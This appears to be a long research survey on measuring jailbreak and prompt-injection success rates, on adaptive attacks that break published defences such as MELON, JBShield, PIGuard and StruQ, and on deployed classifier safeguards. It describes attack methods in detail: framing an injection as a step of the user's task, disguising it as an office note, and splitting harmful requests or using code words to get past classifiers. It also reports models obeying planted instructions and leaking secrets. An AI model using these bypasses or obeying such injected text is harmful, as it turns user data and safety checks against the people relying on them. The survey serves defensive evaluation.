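A measured success rate of zero doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in 100 attempts is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so 100 failures in a row rule out only rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. In general, N attempts without a success rule out rates above about 3/N, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a success.

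### Why attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some requests are much harder than others, so the success rate usually rises more slowly than the formula predicts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* fitted a power law, −log(success rate) = aN⁻ᵇ, where N is the number of attempts. For example, if ten times as many attempts halve the left-hand side, a success rate of 10% rises to 32%, and another tenfold increase in attempts raises it to 56%. Later work reported that the success rate eventually starts to rise faster again, which *Escaping Alignment* attributes to the limited size of the test sets.

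Some attempts also repeat earlier ones. If a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, sending that prompt 100 times amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the different replies to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means that few attempts were repeats.

Success rates also differ between people. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests and red-teaming competitions, lists 5.7 million messages from 4,508 participants for one group of 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. If every message had the same independent chance of success, anyone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Participants sent over 1,200 messages each on average, but only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Many of the rest may have given up after a few messages,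 but skill and the choice of target probably explain part of the gap.

### What further rounds add

Attackers can also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to work. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measures this on 21 tasks. In each task, one model does a job such as reviewing code or assessing a supplier, while an attacking model controls part of what the first model reads. A program checks the first model's output for a forbidden result, such as a leaked password.

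Three models each played both attacker and defender in 945 battles of up to 15 rounds. The attacker could see all the earlier replies, but the defender started each round afresh. The table shows the share of battles in which the defender had failed by a given round.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
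| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

These figures come from the revised paper. In the conference abstract by Jain and colleagues, the rates after 15 rounds were 8.3% to 19.0%. In a one-round test, all three models would have looked nearly perfect, and the rates were still rising when the test stopped. If the 15 rounds had been independent attempts, each with the first-round success rate of 0.3%, the cumulative rate would have been about 4.7%, less than half of what the attackers achieved. However, the first-round rate is based on only three successes.

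A separate experiment directly tested the effect of learning. On three of the tasks, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers without that history won none with the same limit of 15 attempts. The attackers' success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defending model could see the earlier rounds, so a service where attackers can open a new chat is easier to attack.

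Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini have opposite weaknesses that the averages don't show. In one task, a coding assistant had to keep a previous user's password secret. In a larger repeat of this task, Claude leaked the password in 30 of 60 battles, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. In one case, Claude declined to share the password and then printed it while explaining how to encode special characters. In another task, the model had to decide whether to accept a conference paper whose authors had slipped false review scores into their reply. Gemini accepted the paper in 26 of 60 battles, GPT-5.4 in 1 and Claude in none. A benchmark with more tasks of either kind would rank the models differently.

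The choice of attacker mattered as much as the choice of defender. Claude won 16.8% of its battles as the attacker, while GPT-5.4 won 5.4% against the same three defenders. Most combinations of task, attacker and defender had five battles, and Jain and colleagues calculate that zero successes in five is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%.

### Who decides that an attack worked?

Most testers use a model to judge whether an attack succeeded. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared such models' verdicts on 596 replies with the majority votes of people. A classifier trained for the task had a *precision* of 0.835 (the share of the replies it flagged that were harmful) and a *recall* of 0.974 (the share of harmful replies that it flagged). Three general chat models had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94, but recalls of only 0.06 to 0.65.

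Suppose that an attack really succeeds on 50 of 100 requests. If those figures carry over, the classifier finds 49 of the 50 and flags 58 replies in all. The chat model with the lowest recall finds three, and flags three or four. The same attack then has a success rate of 58% in one paper and 3% or 4% in another. A tester who knows a judge's precision and recall can correct for them:

true rate ≈ reported rate × precision / recall

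That correction fails if the attack also changes how the judge rates the reply. When the researchers added innocent framing around the harmful text without altering it, the chat models' verdicts changed in 57% to 100% of cases. Adding one sentence of refusal at the start changed them in 39% to 88%. This is a practical problem because models sometimes refuse and then help anyway.

Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites results for two Claude models under the same jailbreak. A rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that HarmBench's judge agreed with people more often than three other judges did, but it still got 18% of replies wrong in one of two settings.

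Rando and colleagues note that many judges count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the content is harmless. They also point out that a defence could use the judge's own model as a filter and block whatever it flags. Such a defence would get a perfect score but still let through every harmful reply that the judge misses.

Fixed scoring rules can also miscount successes. In one of Jain and colleagues' tasks, the attacker wins if a code reviewer approves a vulnerable program. Some attackers won by submitting a version with the flaw repaired. Leaving out the approvals that looked like this lowers the total from 108 successes to 97, while searching the whole output for forbidden text raises it to 152. The same 945 battles can therefore give a success rate of 10% or 16%, depending on the rule.

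One remedy is to write separate criteria for each request. For *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each of 500 adversarial prompts, and a panel of models answered them for each reply. The panel thereby checked whether the reply contained specific help that isn't easy to find elsewhere, which is much closer to what matters than whether the model refused.

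Even a detailed reply from a jailbroken model may be wrong. Earlier research found that jailbreaking reduced models' abilities, an effect called the "jailbreak tax". Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't count on it as protection.

### Counting what the attacker spends

If one model complies on the first attempt and another only on the tenth, the attack success rate after ten attempts is 100% for both. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue for measuring the attacker's effort. It adds up the computation used by the target, the judge and any attacking model, and records how much an attack needs to succeed on half of the requests.

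On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, ready-made jailbreak templates needed 23 trillion operations per request to reach that point, while GCG, the gradient-guided token search, needed 400 trillion. A success rate at a fixed number of queries does not reflect this difference in computation.

The choice of attack can also decide whether a defence appears to work. After ten steps, PAIR succeeded on 98% of requests to the original Qwen3-4B and 75% of requests to a version with additional safety training. GCG's success rate after ten steps rose from 36% on the original to 67% on the safety-trained version. Ten steps is a very short run for GCG, but a tester who used only one of these attacks would have reached the wrong conclusion about whether the training helped against the other.

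### FAR.AI's price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, measures attacks on commercial models by what they cost the attacker in dollars. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for four leading models. They used 360 requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half are technical questions that are dangerous whatever the stated purpose, and half openly state a harmful aim.

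The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request, and the others add to it, for example by assigning the model a persona, encoding the text or following up on the reply. There are more than 100 million valid combinations. The team drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Every combination then went through a series of tests, separately for each model and type of threat:

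1. Send 8 requests, and continue if at least 4 succeed.
2. Send 24 different requests, and continue if at least 12 succeed.
3. Send all 72 requests for that type of threat. If at least 54 succeed, which is three-quarters, the combination counts as a universal jailbreak.

Running the cheap tests first saves money because most combinations fail them. The high final threshold distinguishes a reusable technique from a chance success and prevents a few ambiguous requests from determining the result.

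| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $58 is the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Where the search found none, the team used the rule of three to calculate a lower limit on the cost per jailbreak. "Over $14,000" is such a limit, so it can't show which of the two models is stronger.

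The price also depends on the definition. For cyber attacks alone, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 at $24. The technical report estimates that an attacker would pay $206 to find a first jailbreak and confirm it on 103 requests, allowing for near-duplicates among the successes. Grok was the cheapest to break and Gemini the second cheapest under every setting the team tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices.

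The judging probably makes the models look somewhat safer than they are. GPT-5.4 mini scored each reply for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and an attack counted as successful only if the reply passed all three. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, this method wrongly marked 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If the misses were evenly spread, a technique would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%. In biology, where the method missed a third of successful attacks, even a technique that always worked would average a measured 67% and fail the test. The misses can't be spread quite that evenly, since ten combinations passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. But they may help explain why the random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models.

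Timm and colleagues argue that the judges' errors don't affect the comparison, because the judges made them at similar rates on different models. That holds for Grok and Gemini. But the human-labelled sample contained no successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models, so nobody knows how often the judges miss one on those models.

The team lists other limitations. The prices apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. All the attacks were static, because running a new search against each model for every request would have cost too much. One excluded method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, has beaten a safety classifier for $330, so $14,000 is a lower bound only for the kind of search the team used.

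FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model's safeguards must stop any known or easily found combination of these techniques from reliably getting usable help with the five types of threat. The standard requires only defences that other developers have described publicly and already use. Timm and colleagues state that a model can meet it and still be insecure, and that it mainly identifies products whose developers could have done better.

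### Other ways to keep score

Testers can also measure how long it takes to find an attack. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, though every system tested could still be jailbroken. MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, uses a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a system's safety score on ordinary harmful requests and its score under publicly known jailbreaks. This isolates the effect of the attack, but it can make a poor system look good. A system that drops from 60% safe to 55% has a smaller gap than one that drops from 95% to 80%.

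Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. The company keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, and it uses both single messages and longer conversations. These are its results for three models released in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
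| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

We can't tell from an average attack success rate of 1.4% whether a system has a universal jailbreak. Many techniques could each work on a few requests without any of them working on three-quarters of requests. Or one technique could work nearly every time while dozens of others never do. The second case would be much worse, because an attacker who found that technique could keep using it.

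A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on FAR.AI's measure or Gray Swan's. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December that avoids this problem. Its score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests on the same subjects that it answers, with more weight on the refusals. The index combines four public tests, one based on FORTRESS, with a new one that applies common jailbreak techniques.

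In Knight and colleagues' 2025 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 out of 100 for risky help and 22 for refusing harmless requests, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 78 and almost zero. A combined score can give similar marks to a cautious model and a permissive one, so anyone choosing between them needs to see both rates.

Artificial Analysis restricts the index to harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias. It tests commercial models through their developers' services, with whatever filters those include, but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. This is realistic, because anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters off, but an open model's lower score may reflect the missing filters rather than weaker training.

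## Why do language-model defences fail once the attacker adapts?

Developers of new language-model defences often report attack success rates close to zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues tested twelve of these defences and got past all of them, most with a success rate above 90%. The title refers to the attacker's advantage of seeing the defence before choosing an attack. The developers had mostly tested their defences with fixed sets of old attacks, or with general search programs that they ran briefly and did not adjust to the defence. Nasr and colleagues considered this worse than the testing of image classifiers ten years earlier.

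### How the attacks worked

The researchers chose the method that seemed most likely to beat each defence. For eight of the twelve defences, they ran a search program in AgentDojo, the test environment for agents. A language model read a sample of earlier injections and the agent's reactions to them, then wrote new ones. The program planted these, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. The scores gave the search something to improve on before any injection worked, which a yes or no for each attempt would not have done. The search was limited to 800 queries per case.

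For the other four defences, they trained an attacker with reinforcement learning and gave it the method section of the paper describing the defence.

The table shows results for two underlying models, as percentages of the 80 test cases. The first column of figures gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Defence | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack, GPT-5 Mini | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
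|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| PromptGuard | 72 | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

(The attack figures for Protect AI leave out some tasks that the filter made impossible.)

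The static attack is a single hand-written template that comes with AgentDojo. It never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a static test on that model would give any defence a perfect score. The search succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of cases.

Most of the defences made little difference to an adaptive attacker on Gemini. GPT-5 Mini resisted attack better, and Spotlighting may have given it some protection. But the search ran only once per case, and its results vary a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

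### Prompting

Spotlighting marks untrusted material so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material. Both are meant to keep the model on the user's task.

Nasr and colleagues also tested two defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, on Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist prompt injections. The static attack succeeded in 1% of cases against Spotlighting and 4% against Prompt Sandwiching, while the adaptive search succeeded in 99% against both.

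Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's action as a step towards completing the user's task. For example, if a user asks who is coming to a meeting, the attacker might write in the planted text that the full list is available only after the agent has emailed a certain address. Reminding the agent of its task doesn't help, because the agent sends the email in order to do the task.

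RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, uses gradient search to find the best wording for a protective prompt. The trained attacker beat it on 98% of HarmBench requests, and GCG, the gradient-guided token search, beat it on 96%.

### Training on known attacks

StruQ and Meta SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions in the part of its input that holds data. Circuit Breakers trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when that processing turns towards harmful content. All three train on attacks collected or generated in advance.

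Meta SecAlign's designers reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. The trained attacker succeeded every time against StruQ, usually by imitating a message from the system's operator. It also succeeded on every HarmBench request against Circuit Breakers.

A model trained on example attacks may learn what the examples look like rather than the general rule. Andriushchenko and colleagues found the same with R2D2, a model trained specifically to resist GCG. Their hand-written template and random search succeeded on every request. Narrow training can even make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an experiment in which the added training attacks clustered around two templates. After training, the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

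Adversarial training of image classifiers works because it attacks the current model at every training step. Doing this with text is much harder because no search reliably finds the worst-case input using little compute, though OpenAI's GPT-Red is a large-scale attempt.

### Filters

PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small language models trained to tell ordinary text from known jailbreaks and injections. Model Armor is Google's commercial filter. A filter is easy to add because the main model stays unchanged, but the filter is also a neural network that an attacker can fool. The search program received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt, so it could attack the filter and the agent together.

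Many of the injections that got through read like office notes. One described deleting a file as part of the company's rules for rescheduling meetings. Such a note isn't suspicious out of context, and a filter strict enough to catch it would also block real notes. PIGuard was the hardest filter to beat, but attacks on Gemini still succeeded 71% of the time, and the filter reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

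*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A simpler filter, ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user received it, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Such code can look for a known password, but nobody can write an equally exact check for harmful advice.

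### Secret knowledge

Some defences depend on the attacker not knowing how they work. MELON, for example, runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request the second time with a harmless instruction to summarise the material. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from planted text rather than from the user.

With Llama-3.3-70B as the underlying model, the search bypassed MELON in 76% of cases without using any information about it, because it happened to find injections that worked only in the real run. The rate rose to 95% when the researchers gave the attacker full details of MELON. The attacker could then write text that triggered the action during the user's real task but instructed the agent to behave normally if asked for a summary.

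Data Sentinel tests text by asking a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring that text. If the model fails, the text probably contains an injection. The trained attacker got past this by redefining the task instead of telling the model to drop it. For example, the planted text described judging a message's mood as a way to decide whether it was spam. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

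The 76% attack success rate against MELON also shows that keeping a defence secret is weak protection even while the secret holds, because an attacker can find a working attack by chance without knowing why it works.

### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues held a public contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote injections for AgentDojo agents and watched each agent's reasoning and actions as it ran. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, but together they beat every challenge.

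People and the search program both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search program succeeded on 69%.

The typical contestant wasn't necessarily better than the search program, because many people worked on each challenge independently while the program had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 challenges. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

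The average contestant's results are a poor measure of a defence. On one task, 23.8% of submissions beat Gemini 2.5 Flash with the PromptGuard filter in place, but only 9.3% beat it with no defence. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably comes from who took part and how much practice they had.

Models have improved since then. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues reported in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) that injections from a large public contest succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. But those injections were carried over from attacks on other models, and a static test like this doesn't show that attackers would fail if they could adapt.

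The Google DeepMind researchers then assigned 16 AI agents to each scenario. The agents shared notes and their best attempts, and had 320 tries between them. They tried to make the target model do something harmless but unrelated to its task, such as recording a blood-pressure reading while booking a tutor. The test measures whether a model obeys planted instructions, not whether it recognises harm, so the results do not predict how often real attacks would do damage. The tests also ran without the company's filters outside the model.

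When the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the hardest target was Gemini 4 Argon itself. It withstood 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and all 320 in 66%. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted in 1% of scenarios.

The strength of the attacking model made a large difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted for 150 tries in 73% of scenarios when the attacking agents ran on the same model, but in only 34% when they ran on Argon. A good result from an adaptive test can therefore go out of date as soon as a stronger attacking model appears.

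### Eight defences of agents

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had already given reason to distrust defences of agents. The study tested eight defences on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, using 100 test cases and assuming an attacker with full access to the agent and the defence.

Against the detectors, they used GCG to look for a string of tokens that would fool the agent and the detector together, by lowering

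α × L(agent) + (1 − α) × L(detector)

where each L is the loss for one of the two goals, and α sets the balance between them. A trained detector caught 61% of plain injections, but only 1% of those with an optimised string on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

The researchers changed the attack in different ways for other defences. They got past a filter for improbable text by replacing GCG with a method that produces readable text. Another defence reworded all outside material before the agent read it, so they optimised a second string that made the rewording model reproduce the original attack string intact.

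All eight defences failed in more than half of cases. But on the Llama agent, ordinary injections had succeeded in only 9% of cases even with no defence, so much of the rise in attack success reflects a generally stronger attack and not just a flaw in the defences.

One of the eight defences was fine-tuning the model to resist injections. The training examples were all attacks that had already failed against the original model, so they included none that it was vulnerable to. Fine-tuning cut the success rate of ordinary injections on the Vicuna agent from 56% to 12%, but an adaptive attack succeeded more than 50% of the time.

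### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

Some designers test against adaptive attacks and still get a misleading result. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) presented a defence that examines a model's internal activity as it reads a prompt. The defence measures a "toxic" signal, which separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and a "jailbreak" signal, which separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. It flags a prompt only if both signals are high. It can also adjust the model's activity to strengthen the toxic signal and weaken the jailbreak signal.

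JBShield cut the average success rate of known jailbreaks from 61% to 2% across five open models. Its designers also tested it against a version of GCG adapted to weaken the toxic signal and strengthen the jailbreak signal, and reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama-3-8B.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, could find neither the exact loss function nor the code for that test, so they built their own attacks. Suppressing only the model's tendency to refuse succeeded 6.1% of the time, because JBShield caught nearly every attempt. Their final attack lowered

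refusal signal + (toxic signal)²

and its success rate was 53.4%. It left the jailbreak signal high every time, but this didn't matter, since JBShield needs both signals to flag a prompt. With JBShield's adjustments to the model's activity in place, the attack still succeeded 30.7% of the time.

These rates exclude requests for which the search produced no candidate. Counting all 100 requests, the final attack and a simpler version that targeted only the toxic signal each succeeded on 47. The essential step was noticing that an attack had to beat only one of the two signals.

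Derya and Sunar then designed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification. It measures the refusal signal at three layers of the network and at the last five tokens of the prompt, which gives 15 numbers. It then computes how far this set of numbers, f, lies from the average for harmless prompts, and does the same for plain harmful ones:

d = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) )

Here μ is the average, and Σ describes how much the 15 numbers usually vary and how they vary together. The formula, known as the *Mahalanobis distance*, counts a deviation as large if it is unusual for that kind of prompt. The detector flags a prompt that is far from both groups. It lets plain harmful requests through because the model normally refuses them by itself.

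The detector caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield when its threshold was set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts. The researchers then attacked the detector with full knowledge of how it worked, and their best attack succeeded 7% of the time. The attacker has to suppress the refusal signal to get an answer but preserve it to look harmless, and usually can't do both.

This attack averaged 515 search steps, roughly the length of an ordinary GCG run, so needing that many steps would not deter a serious attacker. Derya and Sunar point out that this is 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield took, but that attack was unusually quick, at about 40 steps on average.

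The adaptive test also covered only attacks that add a string of tokens. The new detector missed 42% of prompts from PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request, even though nobody had adapted those prompts to evade it. JBShield missed 23%. An attacker who knew this could use PAIR instead. All the experiments used one model, and no outside group has yet attacked the new defence as Derya and Sunar attacked JBShield.

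### Is such an attacker realistic?

Real attackers seldom have hundreds of attempts and detailed feedback. Someone who plants text on a web page usually can't see an agent's reasoning or a filter's confidence score, and may not know what the user asked for. Queries cost money, and repeated suspicious queries may be noticed. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* cites both as reasons to compare attacks under equal, limited budgets. Damianakis and Psounis tell their attacker the user's task and allow it many attempts, a set-up they call "deliberately permissive".

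Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. Following Kerckhoffs' principle, they assumed an attacker who knows the system, and they also gave the attacker plenty of computing power. A good cipher is secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone can perform. But they argue that a defence doesn't offer that kind of security if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can beat it in a day.

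Their results suggest that most of these defences would fail even against an attacker with a much smaller budget. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, when the search succeeded, it typically found its first working injection after 14 queries with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. It usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries. An attacker could run that many tests on their own account with the same product, then plant only the finished text.

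Limiting what the attacker can see makes more difference. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker that doesn't know the user's request or which defence is in place, and learns only how often each injection works. The attacker had six rounds to improve existing injections. PIGuard, which had blocked every static attack, failed in 28% of cases on GPT-4o-mini but only 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nasr and colleagues had reached a 71% attack success rate against the same filter on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models and test cases differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a filter can stop many attacks from an outsider with little feedback. It still offers far less protection than its perfect result against static attacks implies.

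Making attacks more laborious also helps less if attackers can reuse successful strategies, because they don't have to find a new one for each attack. Kurakin and colleagues had agents running on Gemini 4 Argon attack Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the agents started from scratch in each scenario, Flash withstood 150 tries in 35% of cases. When they could save successful strategies and reuse them in later scenarios, it did so in only 5%.

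### What would a convincing evaluation contain?

In a test of a defence, the attacker needs to work against the defended system from the start. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a weaker, non-adaptive test, in which testers optimise injections against an undefended model and then try them on the defended one. *AttriGuard* (2026) comes closer to what is needed. Its designers gave their attacker a description of the defence, feedback on which actions it had blocked, and 200 evaluations per case.

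Some benchmarks leave out adaptive attackers so that every defence faces the same test. *AgentSecBench* (2026) does this because comparisons mean little if one defence faces a stronger attack than another. But attacks that look equally strong may work much better against one defence than another. Giving every attacker the same budget, knowledge and feedback is also fair, and it lets each attacker adapt to the defence it faces.

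The report should include the same attack's success rate with no defence. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the static attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases, so every defence on that model appeared to work. The report should also show how success rises with the number of attempts. If success is still rising when the test ends, the final figure reflects the number of attempts allowed more than the strength of the defence.

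Testing with one attack method can miss weaknesses, even if the method adapts. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker for 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker could use only one technique, which imitates the turns of a conversation, the model resisted in 36%. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but had not fully exploited it. Damianakis and Psounis therefore propose reporting which techniques succeeded at least once, alongside the success rate.

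Testers also need to check the attacker. In *MetaPI* (2026), a GPT model used as the attacker succeeded in only 29% of attacks, partly because its safety training made it refuse to write injections. Someone who used only that attacker could mistake its refusals for a strong defence. Automated attackers also exploit errors in scoring, so Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand.

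Testers should also measure how the defence affects ordinary work. *MetaPI* found no existing defence that was both highly secure and highly useful under adaptive attack, though some designs that restrict what an agent may do held up better in Ma and colleagues' tests. Nasr and colleagues left out designs that set an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack could not have worked on most of the test tasks. So their results don't show that every possible defence fails.

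Even a thorough test can only, in their words, "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They advise designers to attack their own defence by hand, since designers know it best, and then make it easy for others to try. That means releasing the code for the attacks as well as for the defence. Without the attack code, Derya and Sunar could not tell why the adaptive test of JBShield had found nothing.

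## What protects deployed language models against misuse, and how well?

A company that runs a language model on its own servers can screen every conversation, close accounts, choose who gets access, and change its safeguards soon after it learns of a new attack. Most of the defences in those studies lacked these options. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this combination "defense in depth". If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. But the failures are seldom independent, because attackers look for a trick that beats both layers at once.

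### Refusal training

The innermost layer is the model's own training. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals and reward it for declining. This stops people who ask directly but does much less against disguised requests. The same network interprets a request and determines whether to refuse it, so a cover story that changes the interpretation also changes the decision. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Claude model with no other safeguard refused only 14% of a set of jailbreak attempts.

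### Classifiers trained from written rules

To train a safety classifier, a developer needs a great many examples of harmful and harmless conversations, including attacks that nobody has tried yet. Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, generated most of theirs from a *constitution*, a list of rules in plain language:

1. People write down what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining the properties of household chemicals, and the blocked list includes purifying restricted ones.
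2. A language model with no refusal training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless replies to them.
3. Programs translate and reword these examples and wrap them in known jailbreaks. A model that has read descriptions of jailbreak techniques also invents new attacks.
4. The developers add ordinary harmless conversations, collected from contractors, and train the classifiers on the whole set.

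The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones, because without them the classifier might learn to block anything that mentions chemistry. When a new threat appears, the developers can edit the rules and generate new data.

The input classifier checks the prompt. The output classifier has a harder job, because chatbots display their replies as they write them. It therefore has to predict, after every token, whether the complete reply will turn out to be harmful. Its training lowers

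λ × L(next token) + Σ over t of L(y, p(harmful | first t tokens))

where y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and each L is a loss. The first term keeps the classifier practised at predicting text, and λ sets its weight. In use, the system stops the reply as soon as the predicted probability passes a threshold.

With both classifiers in place, the share of jailbreak attempts that got through fell from 86% to under 5%. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the share of refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

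Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype, in a separate trial from Anthropic's eight-question public contest. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours on it, though the figure could be as low as 3,200. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six with a similar level of detail to an unprotected model's answers.

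A mistake in the surrounding software caused one participant's apparent success. The software sent up to 128 more tokens of a reply after the output classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this mistake.

The prototype did well against human attackers but refused far more harmless requests than the later version did. The paper's evidence that the later version resists attacks comes mainly from automated tests.

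### What got past them, and the 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing of the older design found two kinds of attack. One splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, for example by scattering them through a computer program, and has the model put them together. The other gets the model to answer in code words, so that the output classifier sees what looks like a recipe for something innocent. Each classifier saw only one half of the conversation, which did not look dangerous by itself.

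These attacks also made the model less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The loss varied so much that Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find versions that reduce accuracy less.

Their first remedy was an *exchange classifier*, which evaluates the reply together with the prompt. It used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers. To reduce this, they put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller one can raise many false alarms without much harm, because a flag only sends the exchange to the larger classifier. About 10% of traffic reached the larger classifier.

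The biggest saving came from *probes*. While a model writes, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, its internal activations. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

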